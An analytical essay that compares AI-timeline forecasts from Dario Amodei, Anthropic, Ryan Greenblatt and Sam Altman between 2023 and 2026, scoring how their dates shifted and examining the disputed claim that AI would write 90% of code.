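Amodei qualified the date in 2026. In his January essay he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" of the early date and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. He gave the same range of one to two years in Davos that month. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he was 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to two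 years, or "maybe more like one to three". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* made the forecast conditional. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvements that developers see as they train models with more computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer".

Before these statements, the table lists an older one that Amodei made on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. That statement was about a lower standard than powerful AI.

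| Statement | Wording | Target date | Stated wait | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Amodei, Dwarkesh Podcast | Like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's talk | August 2025 to August 2026 | 2–3 years | "could happen" |
| October 2024, Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest | At least 15 months | "could" |
| February 2025, Amodei, statement | "by 2026 or 2027" | 2026 or 2027 | About 1–3 years | "possibly"; "almost certainly" by 2030 |
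| March 2025, Anthropic, submission | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | About 1½–3 years | "could" |
| March 2025, Anthropic, web post | "late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About 1½–2 years | "we expect" |
| September 2025, Clark, as Redwood Research reports | Something like the March view | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About 1–1½ years | Not given |
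| January 2026, Amodei, essay | "as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 to January 2028 | 1–2 years | "a decent chance" |
| Early 2026, Amodei, Dwarkesh Podcast | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | Early 2027 to early 2029 | 1–3 years | "50/50" |
| June 2026, Amodei, essay | "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 1–2 years | "likely", if scaling continues |

None of the dates for powerful AI moved clearly earlier, so they show no sign of optimism drift. If anything, they moved later. The forecast's midpoint went from about January 2027 in the March 2025 post to about December 2027 in June 2026, a slip of 11 months in 15 months, or a slope of about 0.7. Anthropic produced the submission for the same occasion as the post, but its midpoint is about May 2027. Starting from the submission gives a slip of seven months and a slope of about 0.5, which is about a third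 lower. Phrases like "a year or two" are also too rough to show whether Amodei changed his mind between January and June.

Amodei's margin of error probably explains the revision. He told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised if his hunch was off by a year or two, and with that margin late 2026 and 2028 are hardly different forecasts. He also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". If progress was on schedule, he had no reason to move the date. A forecaster who gave powerful AI the same chance of arriving every month would have made a similar revision without any news, because her median wait would never shrink, but Amodei instead expects smooth progress along a curve.

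His confidence that powerful AI will come at all has grown much more than his dates have moved. He told Patel that when he first saw models improve with scale in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that they would become powerful AI. By 2026 he put the chance at 90% within ten years, and he thought a much higher figure was hard to justify because of risks such as an invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. This is growing optimism in the sense used here, but the 2019 figure is his own recollection and may be unreliable. In the same interview he recalled saying in 2024 that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he wrote.

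Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying all the computing power it could get if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and that he was less sure how soon customers would pay for powerful AI than how soon it would exist. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of around $10 billion. If the company assumed this growth would continue and bought $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027, it would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after powerful AI, or even five. The argument is reasonable, since a one-year error could ruin the company, but it makes Anthropic's spending weak evidence of how firmly its leaders believe in the date.

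### Is the 2023 forecast about the same thing?

In early 2025, some critics thought Amodei's date had been slipping since 2023. He and Anthropic were then predicting powerful AI for 2026 or 2027, but the critics objected that he had promised something very similar 20 months earlier and that it still seemed two or three years away. They considered an AI like a well-educated human and an AI like a highly intelligent one roughly the same, and had never heard him explain the difference. Others replied that talking like an educated person is a much lower standard than doing original research.

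The transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast supports the second reading. Patel asked when AI would be "something kind of human level", and Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour could be two or three years away. He immediately added that this might not be the level at which models could take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He explained that a model better than the average person at every task might still add little to AI research, where it would have to speed up the work of the thousand best experts. He also expected companies to take a long time to fit chatbots into their work.

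The critics' arithmetic is also slightly wrong. Two to three years from August 2023 gives a midpoint of February 2026. The midpoint of Anthropic's March 2025 forecast was 11 months later, although 19 months had passed between the two forecasts. Even if both had been about the same system, the wait would have shrunk from 30 months to 22, so the date would have slipped, but this would not have been a rolling forecast.

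Another remark in the 2023 interview makes it even less likely that the date slipped much. Amodei listed several thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and matching the average person's economic productivity, and said he suspected that "they will all come within a few years". He may have meant within a few years of the interview or of one another. If he meant the first, he already expected AI to take over research by about 2026 or 2027, roughly what Anthropic predicted in 2025.

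By early 2026, the date in Amodei's forecast about conversation had arrived, and Patel told him that the forecast had been right. Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had assumed that a system which could talk like that could also automate large parts of white-collar work, though Amodei had warned that it might not. Patel's judgment is informal, since nobody ran a controlled test with hour-long conversations. But if the 2023 forecast came true as stated, it can't be the first in a series of missed dates for powerful AI.

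Amodei has kept to the higher standard since then. When Patel mentioned people who think AI has nearly reached AGI and only needs time to spread, Amodei said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He added that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

### Greenblatt's checkpoints

Nobody can directly measure whether a model is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so Greenblatt translated the definition into three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to do.

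- It could automate AI research and development fully or almost fully, so that AI would advance without human help at least as fast as it would with human researchers.
- It could do virtually all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any given company or laboratory in most of the relevant fields.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, although there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

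He would count the forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these. That deadline is generous, since he takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year. He considers automated AI research the best test because employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily. The other two might take longer to settle, for example if a company didn't release its best model.

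Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, and "could" suggests perhaps 25%, so he assumed about 50%. He warned against concluding too much from one missed prediction, but thought Anthropic should admit it if this one missed.

Waiting until July 2027 would be too late for anyone who needs to prepare. He could find only one earlier prediction from Anthropic, Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code, and considered it a poor measure of how useful AI is. So he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to estimate what should happen before then. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that the real world of October 2025 was about where the scenario had been in June 2025. To fit the scenario's remaining 27 months into 17, he shortened every interval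 to about 60%. In the scenario, AI can do all of a company's programming six months before powerful AI arrives. In his version the gap is three and a half months, which puts that step in December 2026.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 1.3x | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours, half the time |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
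| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much faster than humans | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given | All or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not given | Powerful AI |

A 3x speed-up means that AI helps the company as much as if all its research engineers worked three times as fast, including in meetings and design. The tasks are a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company, and a task's length is the time it would take a competent engineer with the right skills but no special knowledge of the project.

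Greenblatt set these checkpoints himself, assuming that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress. A company that expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could miss all of them and still be right, but Amodei describes progress as a smooth exponential, so the assumption fits him well. The schedule is also a middle case. If Anthropic gave 50% to early 2027, it must have given powerful AI a substantial chance of arriving before October 2026, which Greenblatt put above 25%.

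Greenblatt himself gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%, mainly because the schedule required progress much faster than existing trends. He extended METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. From that trend, he projected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He guessed that tasks inside AI companies were harder, so he halved the 16 hours to eight, or one working day. He therefore expected AI in December 2026 to be about where the schedule put it in March 2026.

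He considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that even engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. A breakthrough could help, but he thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend occurred roughly once a decade. The trend could also steepen, but it would have to do so within the next two doublings. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. They pointed out that in eighteen months AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate the job. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

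Even if AI automated all engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not. The last few skills are often the hardest to automate, and AI has often taken more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones. He thought the gap between automated engineering and powerful AI could be one to four years.

### What happened in 2026

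Progress in 2026 was soon faster than Greenblatt had extrapolated. In February, METR reported 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, close to his figure for the end of the year. In May, it reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which reached that figure seven months early. Under his conversion, these results correspond to tasks of six hours and at least eight hours inside an AI company. By this measure, AI reached the March checkpoint roughly on time, or at most a couple of months late.

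The later checkpoints are much harder to judge. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, which Greenblatt's conversion turns into 160 hours on METR's scale. That is far beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, which Greenblatt had warned might become too easy by the end of 2026. AI would have had to improve tenfold between March and June to reach it. Greenblatt's conversion is also a guess, based on models from a period of about six months. If the real factor were 0.25 rather than 0.5, a METR result of 16 hours would mean half a day of company work.

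The speed-up of engineers is no easier to check. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. He was probably describing overall progress, which also depends on computing power and experiments, whereas the 1.8x in the March checkpoint refers to engineers alone. Greenblatt estimates that even a tenfold speed-up of engineers would produce only a 70% gain overall, so an overall gain of 15–20% could mean that engineers work much more than 20% faster. Amodei's figure is too vague to show whether AI reached the checkpoint.

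Amodei's June essay is more informative. He wrote that another year or two of scaling would probably produce powerful AI. The schedule Greenblatt had built for Anthropic put it nine months away at that point, so by then Amodei's own forecast was slower.

Greenblatt had written in advance how people should react to different outcomes. If progress in 2026 was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he would move towards earlier dates, and he thought Anthropic should probably move towards later ones. Amodei's statements did move slightly towards later dates. If AI kept to the schedule through June, with engineers working three times as fast and multi-week tasks usually succeeding, Greenblatt would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, still well below the 50% he attributed to Anthropic. He would then give 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start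 of 2031.

If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, that will be only weak evidence against Anthropic's view. Greenblatt gave this outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic gave it 50%, so it would favour Greenblatt by about 1.9 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should then give Greenblatt's view a probability of about 65%. Anthropic would deserve more credit for being right, because it took the bolder position. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the ratio is 8.3 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, and the same person should give Anthropic's view a probability of about 89%.

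Amodei now wants developers to slow down, which will make the outcome of Anthropic's forecast harder to interpret. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that this would buy "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In 2023, he had said that a deliberate slowdown for safety was the main thing that could stop his forecast from coming true. If companies do slow down and powerful AI is late, Anthropic could reasonably say that its date assumed no slowdown, and critics could reasonably answer that the date was already slipping. The best evidence on that question would be how far AI had come by September 2026, before a slowdown could have had much effect.

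## Anthropic's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Four days after Anthropic gave the White House its forecast of powerful AI before 2027, which nobody can score yet, Amodei made a much shorter-term forecast whose deadline has passed. On March 10, 2025, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked him how AI would affect jobs. Amodei answered that programming was one of the areas where AI was progressing fastest. He said he thought we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". He added, more tentatively, that in a year AI "may be" writing "essentially all of the code".

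In the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. He expected programmers to become more productive while such tasks remained, but he expected AI to take over those tasks too.

The forecast therefore meant that AI would reach 90% of code between June 10 and September 10, 2025, with a midpoint in late July, 4.5 months after the forecast. Anthropic said only that AI might be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026.

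### From all code to Anthropic's code

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant code written by Anthropic's own engineers. But Froman had asked about employment in general, and Amodei went on to discuss every industry, so most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean all code.

On that reading, the forecast failed badly. In September 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew of The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a poor measurement, but these figures are so far below 90% that a better estimate would probably also have shown the forecast was wrong. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, could believe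 that AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, which controls what users see in a website or app. He thought the share was much lower for backend code.

Amodei defended the forecast by narrowing the code it covered. In September 2025 he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with". When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said he meant "on many teams", and "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic.

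He also misremembered when he had made the forecast. In October he said he had made it six months earlier, when it had been seven, and in early 2026 he said eight or nine months, when it had been about eleven. Such slips are common in conversation, but both made the forecast look less overdue than it was.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* left his qualification to Benioff out of the headline and changed "many teams" to "most teams" in the article. According to captions from Salesforce's conference that month, an Anthropic speaker also told customers, without any qualification, that Claude writes 90% of the company's code.

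A forecast about Anthropic's code was likely easier to meet than one about all code. Anthropic's engineers can use its newest models before anyone else, and they have a commercial reason to use them as much as possible. A reader who commented on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* expected AI to write a lower share of the code there, because building AI is harder than building ordinary web apps, but that difficulty probably matters less than the engineers' early access and commercial incentive.

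### Greenblatt's count

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt concluded in October 2025, a little over seven months after the forecast, that the narrower version was still false. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. (Merged lines are those added to a codebase that colleagues use or the company deploys.) He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all code that was of any use, including scripts run once and thrown away.

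He excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably also one-off code that nobody merges. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of thing an employee might have written. For example, if an engineer has Claude build a web page for viewing experimental results, that code counts even if she would otherwise have managed without the page. Anthropic hadn't published a count, so he based his 50% estimate on public statements and private conversations with its employees.

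Greenblatt assumed that Amodei's forecast implied about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Greenblatt himself expected this to take 9 to 15 months in all, which is 2.0 to 3.3 times the 4.5-month midpoint of Amodei's three-to-six-month range.

Greenblatt also thought he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if he had written down his own forecast in March. One bit is a modest win, and means giving twice as much probability to what actually happened. For example, if Amodei gave a 35% chance to missing the six-month deadline, Greenblatt would have given it slightly more than 70%.

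Amodei's failure to admit the missed forecast worried Greenblatt more than the miss itself. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts, when Amodei had a reason to make progress look faster. He asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain how it got that number.

### Later figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code, the share had been in the low single digits.

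Fourteen months after the forecast, the official figure hadn't clearly reached 90%. That makes the stretch factor at least 3.1, near the top of Greenblatt's range. If the share rose steadily from Greenblatt's estimate of 50% in October to the official 80% in May, it would have reached 90% around the end of July 2026, for a factor of about 3.7. This projection is rough because it combines one person's estimate with a company's measurement.

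The official figure may also be too low. Anthropic notes that its method misses some of Claude's work and that the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated. If such code made up a tenth of all merged lines, Claude would have written at least 89% of the rest.

Anthropic's employees had been giving higher figures for months. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. According to ITPro, Mike Krieger, who runs the company's Labs group, told a conference a few days later that for most products "it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". In June Cherny told Fortune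 (2026) that Claude Code had written 100% of its own code.

Other companies were also publicising the percentage of their code written by AI. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) described this as a form of bragging. At the time, Microsoft's figure was 20% to 30% and Google's was over 30%. Google's figure had risen to 75% by April 2026.

| Date | Who gave the figure | What it covers | Share written by AI |
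|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Microsoft | Code at Microsoft | 20–30% |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% |
| October 2025 | Amodei | "Many teams" at Anthropic | 90% |
| January 2026 | Cherny | Anthropic as a whole | "Pretty much 100%" |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | Anthropic as a whole | 70–90% |
| February 2026 | Krieger | "Most products" at Anthropic | "Effectively 100%" |
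| April 2026 | Google | Code at Google | 75% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged lines at Anthropic | Over 80% |

Most of Anthropic's figures can be reconciled. If the products Krieger had in mind accounted for 60% of the company's merged lines, and Claude wrote all of those lines and half of the rest, its overall share would be 80%. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the "90% or more" that its leaders have quoted, saying that their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

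Cherny's claim about the whole company is harder to defend, because the spokesperson's range for the company that same month stopped at 90%. Cherny may have been generalising from his own team, but his claim exceeded the official figure even there, since the spokesperson said Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Google's 75% is hard to compare with any of these figures because companies can count different things. One might count lines that a programmer accepted from autocomplete, while another might count only whole files written by an agent.

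### Was it hype?

Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of "the code" by September 2025, and on a plain reading of his words, it didn't. He then told an audience of potential customers that the forecast was "absolutely true", although AI was probably writing about half of the merged code at Anthropic.

Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it also had a lot to gain from the impression that Claude could do most of their work. By the time it published the 80% figure, it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). A company with the opposite incentives would probably have corrected the headlines, though Anthropic's incentives don't show that Amodei believed something different from what he said.

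However, he was right about the direction of a very large change and roughly right about its size. When he spoke, Claude Code had been available for only a few weeks, and until its release Claude had written almost none of Anthropic's merged code. Seven months later Claude was writing about half of it, and after fourteen months more than 80%. A forecast that the share would stay in single digits would have been much less accurate.

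John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had marked the forecast's anniversary in his calendar because he expected to laugh at it. Instead, he wrote in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code by then, though he gave no data. A study published in *Science* two months earlier had found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. But journal articles describe code from well before their publication, so the study doesn't show how much code AI was writing in March 2026.

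Both cases are partly right. Amodei's forecast was wrong about software in general by its deadline, and nobody has good evidence of when it came true, if it has. At Anthropic, it took two or three times as long to come true as he predicted, or perhaps somewhat more. Defending the forecast as already true in October 2025 was worse than making it, because by then he could have asked someone to measure how much of the code AI was writing.

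### What a share of lines measures

Gruber called the forecast "facile" because it seemed to describe AI writing lines that people would otherwise have written, whereas much of the new code would never have existed without AI. If programmers keep writing 100 lines a day by hand while AI adds 900 lines of tests, charts and small tools, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of theirs.

An 80% share for Claude doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's engineers are writing less code than before. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the remaining 160 would still be more than she used to write in total. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% for the remainder to fall below 100. However, some of those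 160 lines surely came from Claude or other automatic tools, and several engineers say they no longer write any code by hand.

Lines of code also differ in value. Greenblatt's readers pointed out that a company could have nine simple web apps written entirely by AI and one set of crucial algorithms written by hand. If all ten were equally long, AI would have written 90% of the code but perhaps none of the most important part. One programmer said that Claude wrote more than 90% of his lines, but mostly as "a more heavily automated keyboard" under close supervision. He thought it did something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time.

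Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes 30% of her time and AI removes 90% of that, she saves 27% of her day and can do about 1.4 times as much work. She then spends some of the saved time checking what the AI wrote. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Estimates of the productivity gain vary widely. In October 2025 Amodei described teams as roughly ten times more productive, while Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really did write 90% of the code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.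 Anthropic also calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Amodei accepts much of this. When Patel objected that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that computers run, Amodei agreed that lines were "a very weak criterion". He described a series of harder ones: AI writes 100% of the lines, then does 90% of everything software engineers do, including testing and setting up computers, then does all of it, and finally demand for software engineers falls by 90%. But if the criterion was so weak, meeting it late is little evidence that the harder forecasts are on schedule.

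### The next forecast

In January 2026, Amodei made a forecast about one of those harder criteria. Asked in Davos whether he stood by his date for powerful AI, he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end. He prefaced this with "I think, I don't know", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The forecast matters for Anthropic's larger forecast about powerful AI because he expects models that can code and do research to speed up the development of their successors.

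Within weeks he gave Patel a longer estimate, of one or two years until models could do end-to-end coding. The statements may be about slightly different things, since a model could do most of the work well before it could do all of it. Cherny made the bolder suggestion that the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of 2026, as Munis (2026) reports in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*.

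The Davos forecast runs until January 2027. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in Claude Code, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which attempts had succeeded, so the percentages may be unreliable, but such a large rise probably reflects real improvement. The rise made the forecast's "most" plausible, but "all" looked much further away, because people still chose the goals and Anthropic wrote that Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue remained far behind people's.

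The Davos forecast has AI doing much more than the March 2025 forecast did, but in twice the time. It is hard to say whether that makes it more optimistic, and some extra optimism may have been justified because Claude had improved a great deal in the ten months between them. If the Davos forecast runs as late as Greenblatt estimates the earlier one did, its midpoint of nine months becomes 18 to 30 months, or July 2027 to July 2028. One late forecast is weak grounds for correcting another, though the result overlaps with the one to two years that Amodei gave Patel.

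## OpenAI's statements before and after its reasoning models

Altman's forecasts are harder to compare with one another than Amodei's because some are about AGI and others are about superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. But he made several of them within weeks of an important release, so they are useful for checking whether forecasts shift in response to events. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 in September 2024 and o3 that December, encouraged people who expected AGI soon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many users and commentators.

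The table lists the main statements. All are Altman's except the two marked "OpenAI".

| Date | Subject | Wording | Target date | Stated wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (OpenAI) | AI better than experts in most domains | "conceivable" within ten years | By May 2033 | Up to 10 years |
| Early 2024 | AGI | "5 years, give or take" | About 2029 | About 5 years |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | "possible" in "a few thousand days" | 2030 to 2035 | 5½–11 years |
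| November 2024 | AGI | "We basically know what to go do" | None | None |
| December 2024 | AGI | "sooner than most people in the world think" | None | None |
| January 2025 | AGI | "probably" in this president's term | By January 2029 | Up to 4 years |
| January 2025 | First AI agents in the workforce | "may" | 2025 | Up to 1 year |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence | Close | None | None |
| September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | "very surprised" if not | By 2030 | 4–5 years |
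| October 2025 | Intern-level research assistant | A goal | September 2026 | 11 months |
| October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | A goal | March 2028 | 2½ years |
| Autumn 2025 (OpenAI) | "very small discoveries" | "we expect" | 2026 | About 1 year |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | "almost certain" | By December 2035 | Up to 10 years |
| June 2026 | AI beyond human intelligence | Expected | By 2030 | About 4 years |
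| August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | Expected | End of 2026 | 4 months |
| December 2026 | Faster progress | Expected | 2027 | Up to 1 year |

### The months around o1 and o3

OpenAI's 2023 statement, quoted in *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away*, committed the company to very little because it described only what was conceivable. Altman's next estimate came sixteen months later, shortly after the release of o1, when he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) that superintelligence was "possible" in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, presented this as sooner than many people expected, but it was not clearly sooner than OpenAI had expected.

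"A few thousand" days could mean two, three or four thousand. Counted from September 23, 2024, when Altman posted the essay, these readings give March 2030, December 2032 and September 2035. OpenAI's statement sixteen months earlier, read as a date, gives May 2033. The target date therefore moved 38 months earlier, 5 months earlier or 28 months later, and the slope (the change in the target date per month elapsed, in months) could be anything from −2.4 to 1.75.

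His predicted date for AGI hardly moved either. He is often quoted as saying in early 2024 that AGI was "5 years, give or take" away, which means about 2029. In early 2025, in a remark on Taylor's list, he said that it would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029.

Altman's statements became slightly more confident. In November 2024, between the two releases, he told Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, "We basically know what to go do" to reach AGI, a remark quoted in Lockwood's public notes on AI. About two weeks after OpenAI announced o3, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Altman had probably already seen some of o3's results when he spoke to Tan.

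The headline of TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing and gives a date for them, which *Reflections* doesn't do. Altman's only date in that passage was for AI agents. A collection of forecasts drawn from headlines would record a sharp jump towards 2025 because of this reporting mistake.

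Altman also played down the importance of AGI in the same months. Heath, a technology journalist, reported that at a New York Times conference in December 2024, shortly before o3, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". His reasons were that the world would go on in mostly the same way and that superintelligence would still be a long way beyond AGI. An AGI that changes so little is presumably easier to build than the one OpenAI had once said would "elevate humanity", so part of his confidence may reflect a lower standard for what counts as AGI.

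Then, in late January 2025, only weeks after writing the post that had excited people, he complained on X that hype about AGI was "out of control". The newsletter Project Flux reported that he described AGI as a goal OpenAI was still working towards. It speculated that he was lowering expectations so that the company could meet them.

There is therefore little evidence that OpenAI's statements changed in response to o1 and o3. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, cites *Reflections* as a sign that reasoning models had a big impact inside AI companies. That is plausible, because many people in the industry hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at messier work. But the dates Altman predicted barely changed, and the table has no forecast from the spring or summer of 2024 to compare with what he said in the autumn. He also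 had a financial incentive to sound optimistic, since OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion when his September essay appeared, as TechSpot noted.

### GPT-5 and the months after it

GPT-5's poor reception is not a clear example of bad news about AI progress, because OpenAI knew what the model could do before it launched, and bad reviews are not evidence about capability. Some commentators took the reception as proof that progress had nearly stopped, but according to 80,000 Hours, an index that combines many benchmarks put GPT-5 in the middle of the recent, faster trend.

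The more serious bad news built up over 2025. Reasoning models got much better at mathematics and code but were still poor at booking a flight or organising an event. More than two-thirds of their improvement had come from longer reasoning, and developers didn't have enough chips to make it ten times longer again. In response, forecasters on the website Metaculus pushed their date for AGI back by more than two years. A company that knew this could reasonably have pushed back its own date too.

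In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that AI companies had recently built systems smarter than people, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In August, after the GPT-5 launch, he called AGI "not a super useful term". Lockwood reads this as part of a general retreat from talk of superintelligence in 2025. But Altman had already said in December 2024 that AGI would matter less than people thought, so GPT-5 can't have been the original reason for his doubts about the term.

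Sam Altman kept to his timeline. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, the world didn't have "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. He sounded surer than he had a year earlier, but 2030 was within the "few thousand days" he had given then for superintelligence, and a model that does some things people can't do is a lower standard.

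In December 2025, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that in ten more years OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence". His "a few thousand days" in 2024 described what was possible rather than what was nearly sure, so the longer period doesn't necessarily mean he expected superintelligence later. If "almost certain" means 95% and the chance of success is the same every year, that chance is about 26% a year and the median wait is 2.3 years, which would put the median date in spring 2028. The same sentence would also fit a project he expected to finish around 2032, give or take a couple of years. He also wrote that he had "never felt more optimistic" about OpenAI's research and product plans.

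To compare dates for the same achievement before and after the GPT-5 launch, one has to go back to statements from January 2025 or earlier. For the six months before the launch, the table has only an undated remark that superintelligence was close. For the six months after it, the table has five dated claims, each about a different achievement. The closest pair of statements about superintelligence is fifteen months apart, the two differ in confidence, and o3 as well as GPT-5 came out between them. These statements are therefore not enough to calculate an event response for GPT-5. They do make a large drop in optimism unlikely, because a chief executive who had just lost faith in near-term progress would probably not have promised an automated AI researcher within two and a half years.

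### From "spiritual" AGI to AGI by December

In 2026, Altman's wording sometimes changed within days. Early in the year he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". He probably didn't learn in those few days that several breakthroughs were missing. If his answers can vary this much without a launch, a similar change after a launch is weak evidence that the launch caused it.

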